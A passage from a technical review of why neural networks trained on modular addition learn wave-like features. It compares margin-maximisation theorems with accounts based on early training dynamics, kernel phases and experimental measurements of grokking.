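The spectral norm may explain this, because it depends only on the largest singular value, so a matrix can contain additional frequencies of the same strength without its norm increasing. Those frequencies do increase the sum of singular values, which weight decay on a product of two matrices penalises. But in Wang's experiments Muon trained only the hidden weight matrices, and AdamW trained the embedding in every run. Any effect of Muon on the embedding must therefore have been indirect, and the theorems about Muon's margin cover neither this mixture of optimisers nor weight decay.

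A max-margin network would also have an even spectrum, so an even spectrum does not mean that the waves have gone. Wang calls the measure a coarse proxy because it averages the power before comparing frequencies. Sager and colleagues provide more direct evidence from ReLU networks with two hidden layers trained on addition modulo 31. Cosines of a+b−c explained 50% of the variance in the scores with Muon and 54% with Adam.

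Sager and colleagues also counted how many of the 15 input frequencies a network needed to keep 95% of its test accuracy. The average was 6.7 for networks trained with Adam and 9.3 for those trained with deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the output towards the right answer and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. The learning rule can therefore change how many frequencies a network needs, even with the same architecture and task.

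It had a larger effect on the number of neurons. With Adam and an L2 penalty, only about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were effectively in use. When Sager and colleagues rescaled each neuron's gradient so that all neurons received gradients of equal size, the number rose to 254. Two further experiments identified the cause:

- Rescaling only the weight decay of each neuron, and leaving its gradient alone, had almost the same effect.
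- Rescaling the gradient and the decay together left the computation concentrated in the same way as before.

The size of a neuron's gradient relative to its weight decay was therefore the deciding factor, since an L2 penalty under Adam most strongly shrinks weights with small gradients. With AdamW, about 91% of the neurons were in use. With Muon and six other optimisers, run with the same kind of decay as Adam, between 47% and 61% were in use.

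In the quadratic network, max-margin solutions can divide a frequency's share among many or few neurons, so differences in neuron count are not evidence against the theorem. Sager and colleagues also report the average margin on the training data and the total weight norm. The network has three layers of weights, so, ignoring biases, dividing the margin by the cube of the norm normalises it. The normalised margin for equalised gradients is within 4% of that for ordinary Adam, and the one for deep feedback control is 15% below Adam's. By this measure, networks that use 154 and 254 neurons are almost equally good, although the average can be high even when the smallest margin is low.

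## What happens when only part of the table is used for training?

The theorems about features assume that the network trains on every pair, so there are no unseen pairs to test it on. Grokking experiments hold some pairs out. Nanda and colleagues, for example, trained their transformer on 30% of the table.

### What a margin on some of the pairs guarantees

A max-margin solution on a subset has the largest possible normalized margin on the training pairs, regardless of its outputs on the other pairs. The wave solution for the full table has margin γ* on every pair, so the maximum margin on any subset is at least γ*, but another network may have a larger margin on that subset.

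If the subset is small, a network that only memorises does better. Give each of the n training pairs (a,b) its own neuron, with equal weights at u_a, v_b and w_{a+b} and zeros elsewhere. On its own pair, the neuron adds 4 units to the correct score. On a training pair that shares only a or only b, it adds 1 unit to a wrong score, and at most two neurons do this for the same wrong class. The margin is therefore at least 2 units, and the normalized L2,3 margin is at least

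2/(3√3 · n)

This margin is larger than γ* whenever n is below √2·√p·(p−1). For p=71 the threshold is 834 pairs, or 17% of the table. The memorising network gets any held-out pair wrong if the pair shares a row or column with a training pair, because the neurons that respond raise only the scores of wrong answers.

With so few pairs, the wave solution cannot be the max-margin solution. With more pairs, it has a larger margin than this particular memorising network, but that does not show that it has the largest margin of all networks.

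### An early phase and a late phase

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay before generalisation as a switch between two implicit biases, the later of which is margin maximisation.

In the early phase, the network behaves like a *kernel method*, which uses a measure of similarity between inputs that is fixed before training. The method makes a prediction by multiplying the new input's similarity to each training example by a coefficient fitted to the labels, then adding up the results. The network behaves this way as long as its weights keep almost the same direction as at the start. Its scores are then nearly linear in the small changes to the weights, so training amounts to fitting a linear model with fixed features.

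Large starting weights prolong this phase. Suppose training starts from α times some fixed weights, with weight decay λ. While the direction barely changes, weight decay shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt) times the fixed weights at time t. In a network of degree ν, a small change of direction is multiplied by

(αe^(−λt))^ν

in its effect on the scores. If this factor is huge, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the training data. The factor falls to 1 at

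t = (1/λ) · log α

and from then on the network can fit the data only by changing direction substantially.

For example, take a quadratic network with α = 100, λ = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.002. Since log 100 is 4.61, the switch comes at time 46,052, or after about 23 million steps:

| Steps | Scale of the weights | Factor for changes of direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 11.5 million | 10 | 1,000 |
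| 23 million | 1 | 1 |

Starting from α = 10 instead would halve the time to the switch, and so would doubling λ.

Lyu and colleagues proved that the switch is sharp when α is large and λ is small. For any fixed c between 0 and 1, the network classifies like the max-margin linear model on the fixed features just before the switch, at time (1−c)/λ · log α. At some time no later than (1+c)/λ · log α, its weights point almost in the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem for the whole network. As in the earlier theorems about training, a KKT point need not have the largest margin. The proof assumes two classes, a smooth homogeneous network and starting weights that give every input a score of zero.

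Their experiment on modular addition was less restricted. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons and hidden biases on 40% of the table modulo 97, using the learning rate and weight decay from the example. The network fitted its training pairs within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. They used standard starting weights, for which α = 1 and the formula gives no useful prediction. Still, increasing α to 100 or reducing λ delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalised, but gradually and much later.

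A second experiment allows a rough check of the formula. The task was to fill in an ordinary 97 by 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, λ = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1. The formula gives about 230,000 steps, and the test error fell after roughly a million.

#### When the late phase does harm

The late phase improves generalisation only if its norm suits the task. Lyu and colleagues showed this with a network that computes a linear function whose k-th coefficient is u_k² − v_k². Early training favours coefficients with the largest L2 margin. If the late phase reaches a global optimum, the coefficients instead have the largest margin relative to the sum of their absolute values, which favours functions that use few inputs.

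When only 3 of 100,000 inputs mattered, the network fitted 256 examples quickly and generalised much later. On other data, which the true classifier separated with a large L2 margin, the network's test accuracy first reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%. The paper calls this "misgrokking".

#### How well the timing holds

A delay proportional to 1/λ can also arise without margin maximization. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that gradient flow with small weight decay first follows the path it would take without decay, and then, from a time of order 1/λ, drifts towards weights with a smaller L2 norm. They assume that training without decay converges. This excludes cross-entropy on data the network can classify perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit.

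*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) measured the delay for addition modulo 97, with ten runs for each strength of weight decay:

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Average steps | λ × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 1,270 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 1,470 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 | 1,575 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 | – |
| 5 | 0 | – | – |

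The time is only approximately proportional to 1/λ over the range in which every run generalised. The last column would be constant if the relationship were exact, but it rises by about two thirds over that range. The rule fails when the decay is too strong. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) found that 1/(learning rate × λ) fit better. It also found that the leading patterns in the network's kernel became wave-like only after training accuracy was high.

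The weight norm when a network generalises varies less than the time it takes to generalise. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), this norm stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 at λ = 3 over a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time changed sevenfold. But the norm rose to 63 at λ = 0.3 and also increased with p, so networks don't always generalise at the same norm. Lyu and colleagues point out that the norm cannot be the whole explanation in a homogeneous network, which can represent the same classifiers at any norm.

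### Why the early phase does not generalise

The two-phase account does not explain why kernel methods do so badly on modular addition in particular. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) traced this to the symmetry of the task, using the same quadratic network as Morwani and colleagues.

With one-hot inputs and independent random starting weights, gradient descent has no information about the order of the residues. Shuffling the names of the first inputs, the second inputs and the classes gives the same training results with the names shuffled. This property, called permutation equivariance, also holds for the kernel that describes early training. Addition is therefore exactly as hard for such a method as every shuffled version of the addition table, so the method can do well on addition only if it does well on average across all of them.

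A kernel method cannot do that from few examples. Let the target score be p for the correct class and 0 for the others, and subtract the mean, which is 1. The shuffled tables are then spread evenly over a space with (p−1)³ dimensions. After training on n pairs, the method can produce only combinations of np functions, and those functions do not depend on the labels. On average, they capture at most np/(p−1)³ of the squared target. For p=97 and 40% of the table, this is 41%, so the squared error is at least 58% of the error from giving every class a score of zero.

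Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, for some constant C, any permutation-equivariant kernel method trained on fewer than Cp² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of the all-zero predictor. They also proved, for a regression version of the task, that the network's kernel can fit the training data perfectly if the network is moderately wide. These results explain how a network in the early phase can fit its training data and still predict badly on other pairs.

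However, a predictor can have a large squared error and still classify every pair correctly. For example, a predictor that gives the correct class a score of 0.01 and every other class 0 has a squared error almost as large as that of the all-zero predictor. Mohamadi and colleagues do not settle whether the same limit holds for accuracy.

#### Kernels that change

The limit does not apply to kernels that adapt to the labels. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, used a method that fits a kernel predictor, adjusts the kernel according to the predictor's gradients, and repeats both steps. Trained on a random half of the addition table modulo 61, it classified all the remaining pairs correctly. The method uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent. It also fits the labels directly, so a method can learn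 useful features for this task without aiming for a large margin.

They also found that it matters which pairs are missing. When they held out only the 61 pairs of the form (a,a), test accuracy was 0%, because the training set was unchanged by swapping a and b. Removing one more random pair broke this symmetry and raised accuracy to 98% with one type of kernel. With another type, accuracy was 91% after they removed 200 pairs. Training on more of the table therefore does not guarantee better generalisation, at least for these kernels.

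### How a large margin limits the number of errors

For the late phase, Mohamadi and colleagues proved an upper limit on the share of wrong answers. They measure weight size by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute weight, because of its connection with AdamW. Their theorem covers quadratic networks with width between 8p and a constant multiple of p. They construct a network from waves to show that, when no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, the largest margin of such a network on the full table is of order p.

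The theorem covers any network whose ℓ∞-normalized margin on n random training pairs is at least some constant times p. With high probability, its error rate over the whole table is at most about

√(p^(5/3)/n)

up to logarithmic factors. So about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs are enough, and the fraction needed shrinks as p grows.

The proof measures how much noise can be added to the weights without changing the predictions on the training pairs. Random noise of size σ in every weight changes the scores by about √p · σ³, because the network has degree 3 and a width of order p. The predictions stay the same if this change is smaller than the margin, which is also of order p, so σ can be as large as about p^(1/6).

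A network that tolerates a lot of noise does not depend on the precise values of its weights, so there are fewer essentially different networks of this kind. A PAC-Bayes bound, a standard tool in learning theory, uses this to limit test errors. Each weight of size 1 adds about 1/σ², or p^(−1/3), to the bound's complexity term. There are about p² weights, so the total is about p^(5/3), and the training set needs more pairs than that.

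The theorem does not identify the features a network learns, because a network with different features and an equally large margin on the training pairs would have the same guarantee. The waves appear only in the proof that a margin of order p is possible. The theorem's hidden constants also make it hard to apply to any particular modulus. For p=97, p^(5/3) is about 2,050 pairs, or 22% of the table, before accounting for those constants.

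Training may not reach such a margin. Mohamadi and colleagues cite Lyu and Li's theorem to conclude that gradient descent eventually generalises if it has enough data. But the theorem guarantees only a KKT point for the L2 norm, which may not have a nearly maximal ℓ∞ margin.

#### The experiments

Mohamadi and colleagues trained quadratic networks on 2p^(5/3) pairs for several values of p. They used gradient descent with fixed-length steps and an ℓ∞ penalty of strength 10⁻²⁰. A penalty this weak can matter only once the gradient of the loss is almost zero, so most of training was effectively unpenalised.

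- The networks generalised, and their largest weight did not grow with p, which is consistent with the theorem's assumption about the margin.
- The kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, and then changed a great deal. A one-layer transformer behaved in the same way.
- Smaller starting weights reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, and could remove it completely, but they also slowed training down.

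These results support a switch from fixed to changing features. They are weaker evidence about the margin, because many accounts of feature learning would predict the same changes in the kernel.

Mohamadi and colleagues remark in a footnote that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution, contrary to Gromov's claim. They give no measurements. Gromov's trained neurons matched the construction only approximately, so the disagreement may be about how close a match counts as finding the solution, or the different training methods may have produced different weights.

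### Sine activations

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, replaced ReLU with the sine function in networks that add m numbers modulo p. Two sine neurons can then solve the task exactly, because one can compute sin(2πs/p) and the other cos(2πs/p), where s is the sum of the inputs. The score for each answer c can therefore be cos(2π(s−c)/p), the same wave as before.

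If a sine network of any fixed width fits all its training examples, about p examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for it to generalize. This number is close to the smallest possible for training methods that treat all classes alike. The proof counts parameters and does not use margins.

A second bound does use margins and covers sine networks of width 2p or more. If the margin divided by a norm of the output weights is at least a constant, the error rate is at most about p/√n, where n is the number of training examples. This is below 1 only when n exceeds p², the size of the full table for adding two numbers, so the bound is useful only for sums of three or more numbers.

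Huang and Li also tracked normalized margins while training wide sine and ReLU networks with Muon. They ignored the lowest 0.5% of the training margins because rare outliers often dominated them. As they increased the weight decay, the normalized margin and test accuracy both rose, until the decay was so strong that the networks no longer fitted the training data. This happened in all their settings, including two numbers modulo 307 and four numbers modulo 53. It is the most direct evidence that larger margins accompany better generalisation on this task. Weight decay could still have affected the margin and test accuracy separately, since the experiments did not vary the margin on its own.

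### All max-margin solutions on a random subset

*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to describing the max-margin solutions themselves. It studies a ReLU network with trainable embeddings and the ordinary L2 norm. Many different networks can share the largest normalized margin on the training pairs and disagree elsewhere, so the paper's theorem covers all of them. If the training pairs are a random sample of a fixed fraction of the table, however small, even the worst of these networks has an accuracy on held-out pairs that tends to 1 as the modulus grows. The same holds for every family of finite groups in which the order of composition does not matter.

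The proof has two steps. First, a network built from about log p frequencies computes the whole table with a positive margin and a small weight norm, so a max-margin solution on the training pairs needs a weight norm no larger than that to reach the same margin. Second, a network with such small weights can make many errors in only a limited number of essentially different ways. For each of these ways, a random training set is so likely to contain a pair the network gets wrong that, with high probability, it contains one for all of them. A network that fits the training pairs with such small weights therefore cannot be wrong on a fixed fraction of the table.

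This rules out memorising solutions for large p, but it does not show that the max-margin networks use waves. The wave network serves only to bound the weight norm, and the second step does not use the arithmetic of addition. The result also gives no rate. The calculation suggests that p^(3/2)(log p)³ pairs might be enough, but for p=97 this is more pairs than the whole table contains.

In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the share of the table that trained networks needed fell from 33% for p=47 to 20% for p=211. The number of pairs needed therefore grew as about p^1.67, which happens to match the exponent 5/3 in the bound for quadratic networks. But two values of p cannot establish an exponent, and Gu and colleagues note that their trained networks may not be max-margin solutions.

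### The missing theorem about features

No one seems to have derived the max-margin features for a random subset of pairs. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) proves that held-out accuracy can recover while the training loss stays nearly flat, but it still cites Morwani and colleagues' theorem as a result about the full table.

A proof would need a new weighting of the training pairs and the wrong classes, because the uniform weighting no longer cancels the unwanted terms. The right weighting would probably depend on which pairs are missing. The optimal neurons might then be only approximately periodic, with small corrections that depend on the training set. Li and colleagues found nearly single-frequency neurons after training on half of each table, which is consistent with this possibility, but no existing theorem predicts that result.

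## Do the features come from margin maximisation or from earlier training dynamics?

The margin theorems describe where training would end. As Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out, the theorems do not cover when the waves form, and a correct description of the end point may not explain how a network got there. A rival account traces the waves to the start of training, when the weights are small and the network has not yet fitted any data. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because early training also raises a kind of margin.

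### Training while the scores are small

If the weights start small, all the scores are close to zero and every class gets a probability of about 1/p. Lowering the cross-entropy then has almost the same effect as raising

correct score − average of all p scores

averaged over the pairs. This is the average class-weighted margin with equal weights, multiplied by (p−1)/p. He and colleagues note the connection and see it as the reason why margin maximisation predicts the right features. The certificate for modular addition uses the same average, and it showed that a neuron of fixed length does best with a single frequency, three equal strengths and aligned phases.

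Early training raises the average margin over all pairs, whereas late training depends mainly on the smallest margins. Unlike late training, it also updates each neuron separately, because the average is a sum over neurons and the probabilities hardly change. For p=71, the loss starts near log 71, or 4.26 per pair, and Lyu and Li's theorem about late training applies only after it has fallen to about 1.4×10⁻⁴.

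### How one frequency wins

A neuron with random starting weights contains every frequency. For one of these, let U, V and W be complex numbers that give the strength and phase of the wave in each of the neuron's three lists. While the scores are small and there is no weight decay, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the approximate equations

dU/dt = C·W·V̄,  dV/dt = C·W·Ū,  dW/dt = C·U·V

where C is a positive constant and a bar reverses the phase. Each frequency has its own equations, which do not involve the others.

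The equations align the phases. The product U·V·W̄ has the angle φ_u + φ_v − φ_w, which is zero when the phases are aligned. Its rate of change is

C·(|V|²|W|² + |U|²|W|² + |U|²|V|²)

which is a positive real number. The real part of the product therefore grows while its imaginary part stays the same, so the angle shrinks towards zero. If the three strengths are equal, each has to grow only 3.9-fold for a misalignment of 90° to shrink to 1°. He and colleagues prove a similar result for a network that uses the same list for both inputs, where the relation becomes 2φ_u = φ_w. The phases align while the weights are still of the same order as at the start.

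The equations also amplify small differences between frequencies. With aligned phases and equal strengths, the strength r obeys dr/dt = C·r². Suppose one frequency starts at strength 1 and another at 0.9. When the first has grown tenfold, it is 2.1 times as strong as the second, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it is 12 times as strong. Smaller starting weights let the frequencies separate further before the scores become large and the approximation fails.

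A misaligned frequency starts more slowly, and its strength may even fall at first. Solving the equations for three equal starting strengths gives these times until the strength would become infinite:

| Starting misalignment | Time, relative to an aligned frequency |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 60° | 1.08 |
| 90° | 1.21 |
| 120° | 1.46 |
| 150° | 2.04 |

The time is inversely proportional to the initial strength, so a frequency that starts 90° out of alignment needs a 21% higher initial strength to take the same time as an aligned one.

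He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same strength, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with probability approaching 1 as p grows. The margin theorem does not predict which frequency a particular neuron learns.

With weight decay of strength λ, any frequency whose take-off time is longer than 1/λ shrinks to zero. The equations have the same solutions as without decay, except that all strengths are multiplied by e^(−λt) and the process slows down. Even if training continues forever, it gets only as far along the original solution as training without decay would get in a time of 1/λ.

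#### Why waves?

These equations describe the weights as waves, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives those waves from the training data rather than assuming them. For a fixed a, addition maps every b to a+b, which shifts the residues by a places. The leading part of the gradient for u_a depends on the data only through this shift. Every shift changes only the phase of a complex wave, so writing the weights as waves separates the equations.

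The derivation needs small weights and a smooth activation with a quadratic term near zero, which excludes ReLU. It allows for missing pairs and random labels, which add an error to each weight's gradient with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/p³. The early-training account therefore gives some information about training on a random part of the table, where the margin account has no theorem about features.

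He et al. started each ReLU neuron with a single frequency k and found that the neuron mostly kept that frequency. Its input weights also gained small components at 3k and 5k, as in a flat-topped wave. The best ReLU neurons for the L2 margin also have flat-topped input weights, so this shape does not help decide between the two explanations either.

### Competition between irreps

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend the early-training account to every finite group. They train a quadratic network on the group's full multiplication table in two stages. Each neuron has three unit-length weight vectors and a separate scale. In the first stage, the scales stay fixed at a small value while the vectors change direction. The vectors then stay fixed while the scales grow.

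Their main theorem covers the first stage, with cross-entropy replaced by its small-score approximation. From random starting directions, each neuron converges with probability one to a single non-trivial irrep, or to a pair of complex conjugate irreps. The matrices that describe its three lists within that irrep also become rank one. For a real irrep, the three lists then have the same form as those of the best neurons in the max-margin proof.

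The proof treats training as a process that increases a neuron's average margin, and examines every point where the increase could stop. If the average margin is negative, or if the neuron mixes several irreps or has a higher rank, the stopping point is either unstable or reachable only from exceptional starting weights. The theorem also covers complex irreps, which the max-margin theorem for groups does not. He and colleagues confirmed the prediction on a group of 21 elements that has both one-dimensional and three-dimensional complex irreps.

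The theorem describes what happens after infinite time, but the approximation stays accurate only for a finite time. The training procedure imposes the stages, so the network does not move from one to the next by itself.

He et al. call the second stage margin maximisation. They prove that the scale grows at least logarithmically and that the loss falls in proportion to 1/time, provided the lists already give the right answer for every pair. They assume that all neurons share one scale. Increasing that scale raises the margin but leaves the normalized margin unchanged, so in this setting the features and the normalized margin are fixed before the second stage begins.

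#### Why larger irreps win more neurons

Each irrep has its own local maximum of the average margin, and a neuron can settle at any of them. If every neuron reached the highest maximum, all neurons for S4 would learn the sign irrep, as they would for S5. But in an experiment on S4 by He and colleagues, larger irreps were learned by more neurons.

They attribute this to random initialisation. An irrep of dimension d accounts for d² of the |G| independent directions in a weight vector. In S4, each three-dimensional irrep therefore starts with an average of 9/24 of the vector's squared length, compared with 1/24 for the sign irrep.

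The max-margin theorem predicts that larger irreps have a larger share of the norm. For S4, it gives each three-dimensional irrep 41% of the total cubed norm and the sign irrep 3%. Morwani and colleagues found that larger irreps had more neurons, but this is weak evidence for the margin account because a random start with no later coordination would produce a similar pattern.

### Learning features in order

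Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, study training from very small weights with the squared error. They describe it as two alternating steps:

1. Neurons close to zero slowly turn towards the direction that best matches the remaining error.
2. The first neuron to grow large becomes active, and the active neurons together quickly reduce the loss as far as they can.

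What is left of the error then determines which direction the remaining neurons turn towards, so the loss falls in steps.

For modular addition, they take a fixed list x and represent the residue a by shifting x by a places. A one-hot list is the special case in which all non-constant frequencies are equally strong. The best direction for an inactive quadratic neuron is a wave of the strongest frequency in x, with the phase relation adjusted for the phase of x. Each of its three lists has amplitude √(2/(3p)), as in the margin certificate. For one-hot inputs, the neuron again maximises the average class-weighted margin, multiplied by (p−1)/p.

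A group of at least six neurons can learn one frequency completely. That frequency then disappears from the error, leaving the next strongest as the largest remaining one. In an experiment with p=20, x contained three frequencies with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The theory's lower bound on the waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient multiplies the bound by eight.

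The method is an approximation. Kunin and colleagues proved that it matches gradient flow in the limit of tiny starting weights, but the proof covers only a much simpler linear model. The calculation for modular addition also assumes that all the neurons for one frequency activate together.

#### How unequal inputs separate the accounts

The two accounts differ when the frequencies in the input have unequal strengths. Modulo 5 there are only two frequencies. Suppose the first has strength 1 in the input list and the second has strength s. The certificate method shows that if s is below 0.62, a quadratic network with the largest L2,3 margin can use the first frequency alone. The first already separates the right answer from the wrong ones, so adding the second doesn't increase the margin enough to justify the extra weight.

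With s = ½, alternating gradient flows instead predict that the network learns the second frequency after the first. This is not a strict contradiction, because squared error requires the network to reproduce the whole target, whereas a large margin only requires the correct answer to score well above the others.

#### The order of irreps

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to other groups. For two one-hot inputs, a real irrep of dimension d has priority proportional to 1/√d, so the network learns lower-dimensional irreps first. In S5 the priorities are 1 for the sign irrep, 0.50 for dimension 4, 0.45 for dimension 5 and 0.41 for dimension 6. This preference grows stronger when the network has to compose more elements.

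This is compatible with the finding that larger irreps end up with more neurons, because the neurons that align with a small irrep may be fewer but grow sooner.

The order is also consistent with the absence of the six-dimensional irrep from Chughtai and colleagues' networks for S5, which most often learned the sign and standard irreps. Once a network fits its data, it may not go on to learn the irreps that come last in the order. However, the order does not explain why the standard irrep appeared more often than its product with the sign, because the two have the same priority. Their networks also depart from several of the theory's assumptions.

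### When do the features appear?

When a network trains on part of the table, some of the structure appears early and some late. He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on three quarters of the table modulo 23 with strong weight decay. By step 2,200 it had memorised the training pairs, and each neuron already had a dominant frequency, with considerable noise at the others. The network answered about 70% of the test pairs correctly, but only because it treated (a,b) and (b,a) alike. It failed on pairs whose reverse was also missing from the training data.

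From then until about step 10,000, the weights kept growing while weight decay removed the other frequencies, and the test loss fell sharply. Afterwards the weight norm fell and accuracy slowly approached 100%. The early competition had therefore produced a rough version of the features, but the network needed the later clean-up to generalise.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan followed the features more closely after the network had fitted its training data. They measured a *Fourier fraction*, the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' activity over the whole table that depends only on a+b. The fraction is 1 if every neuron responds only to the sum.

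A max-margin quadratic network has a Fourier fraction of only 2/5. If A and B are the angles of a neuron's two input waves, its activity is proportional to

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + cos(A+B) + cos(A−B) + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B

Of the four waves, only cos(A+B) depends on A+B alone. Its squared amplitude is 1 and the others' are 1, ¼ and ¼, so it makes up 40% of the total squared amplitude.

In the main experiment, 20 ReLU networks trained on 80% of the table modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the networks classified every training pair correctly, and the loss in each run stayed around 1.5, varying by less than 8%. Over the same period, the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

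The 2/5 figure is for squaring neurons, so it is not the right comparison for the final value of 0.12. For a single-frequency ReLU neuron, the same calculation gives about 0.114 with cosine inputs and 0.111 with square-wave inputs. The measured values, 0.115 to 0.116, are close to these and so are consistent with the neurons having become waves, though other features could give the same fraction.

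The features also became useful before the network fully used them. At regular intervals during training, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the hidden activity, using only the training pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at step 6,500, while the network itself did not reach that accuracy until step 9,631 at the earliest.

These results fit neither account in its simplest form. The features grew from large first-layer weights after the network had fitted the training data, so the small-score equations do not describe their growth. The loss was also far too high for the theory of late training to apply.

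The normalized margin may well have risen while the loss stayed flat, if the total norm of the weights fell. The hidden weights started with a norm of about 768. During the 7,500 steps, weight decay reduced the norm of what remained of those random weights from about 101 to 3.5, while the training steps could have added at most about 67.

### Waves without gradient descent

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of structure without training a neural network. They used a *recursive feature machine*, which, like Tomàs and colleagues' method, alternately fits a kernel predictor and adjusts the kernel. The adjustment uses a matrix called the average gradient outer product, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to changes in each input coordinate and each pair of coordinates. On modular arithmetic, this matrix developed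 blocks in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Waves give a simple description of such a *block-circulant* matrix for the same reason that they simplify the gradient equations. The predictor fitted the training data exactly from the first round, but its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from near zero to 100% as the matrix changed.

This method has neither competing neurons nor a loss that favours a large margin, so periodic features can arise without either account's mechanism. All three settings share the shift symmetry of addition, which may explain why waves are the natural features. The symmetry does not explain why each neuron in a neural network learns only one wave.

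### Comparing the predictions

For a quadratic network with one-hot inputs and separate input lists, trained on the full table, the accounts compare as follows:

| Property | Largest L2,3 margin | Early competition from small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in each neuron | One | One dominates |
| φ_u + φ_v = φ_w | Exact | Increasingly accurate as the neuron grows |
| Frequencies in the network | All | Almost certainly all, if it is wide |
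| Share of each frequency | Equal | Equal on average, with random variation |
| Scores of wrong answers | Tie exactly | Tie approximately |
| Effect of the norm in the penalty | Can change the features | Little, if the penalty is weak |
| When the features form | Not specified | Before the data are fitted |

The first three rows contain most of the published evidence, and they do little to distinguish the accounts. Full coverage, for example, would be expected even if frequencies were assigned to neurons at random. With 500 neurons and the 35 frequencies modulo 71, the chance that at least one frequency would be missing is about 1 in 50,000.

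#### Equal shares

Random choice would leave the shares somewhat unequal. With 500 neurons, each frequency would have 14.3 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so some would probably have fewer than 8 and others more than 20. A max-margin network can also have unequal counts, but its neurons must then differ in size to compensate.

Without correction, early training dynamics can produce the right waves in very unequal amounts. He et al. report that quadratic networks often train unstably because a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. To correct this, they suggest normalising the gradient or keeping the weights on a sphere.

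#### The "flawed indicator"

He and colleagues also calculated the scores of a network in which every frequency is equally represented and the phases are evenly spread. Apart from a scale factor and a constant, the correct answer to a+b scores 2, the wrong answers 2a and 2b each score 1, and all others score 0. For 3+5 modulo 23, the answer 8 scores 2, while 6 and 10 each score 1. He and colleagues call this pattern a flawed indicator. A max-margin network in Morwani and colleagues' theorem would give all wrong answers the same score.

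The difference comes from the architecture. He and colleagues use the same list for both inputs, so u = v. Each neuron's squared terms then add to the scores of 2a and 2b, whatever its phase, and no combination of aligned neurons can cancel them. The uniform certificate fails for such a network, so the max-margin theorem does not predict that its wrong answers tie.

If each input has its own list and the phases are independent, the extra scores average out and the wrong answers tie as the network gets wider. He and colleagues quote the flawed indicator for networks with separate lists too, but their proof assumes a shared list. The independent phases they observed would remove the extra peaks, so the flawed indicator is not evidence against the margin account.

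#### The choice of norm and loss

The accounts differ more clearly for a quadratic network with ordinary L2 weight decay. Among the networks compared earlier for p=113, one with five frequencies has a 60% larger L2 margin than one with all 56. But a weak penalty hardly affects the equations for early training, so they still predict that a wide network will learn all 56.

The account based on early training dynamics can also explain why Gromov's networks learned the phase relation with squared error and no weight decay. When the weights start small, training with squared error also begins by raising the average margin, which leads to the same competition between frequencies.

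### What margin maximisation can still explain

The best reply for the margin account is that margin maximisation selects among networks that already fit the data, and that the early dynamics leave a wide choice of such networks. Suppose the early phase gave a network 500 perfect single-frequency neurons of equal size for p=71, with random frequencies and phases. Its average class-weighted margin would already be as large as possible. But the correct answer's lead over each wrong answer would vary, with a standard deviation of about 13% of the average. Over all 352,870 combinations of an input pair and a wrong answer, the smallest lead would be roughly half the average, so the normalized margin would be about half of γ*.

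In Morwani and colleagues' runs, the margin rose towards γ*, which required the neurons to adjust their sizes and phases to one another. They cannot do this under the small-score equations, but minimising the penalised loss requires it, because the minimiser for modular addition is exactly a max-margin network. This is good evidence that later training did more than scale up the result of the early competition, though the waves may have formed before then.

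Experiments with large starting weights also suggest that later training plays a role. Lyu and colleagues increased the starting weights a hundredfold, which delayed generalisation but did not prevent it. Such a network has large scores from the beginning, so the small-score equations do not apply to it. Later training can even replace features that a network has already learned, as when some of Chughtai and colleagues' small networks replaced the sign irrep with a larger one late in training.

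However, evidence that features were selected later in training does not always show that the margin was maximised. In He and colleagues' run, for example, weight decay removed the weaker frequencies, which it can do without bringing the margin close to its maximum.

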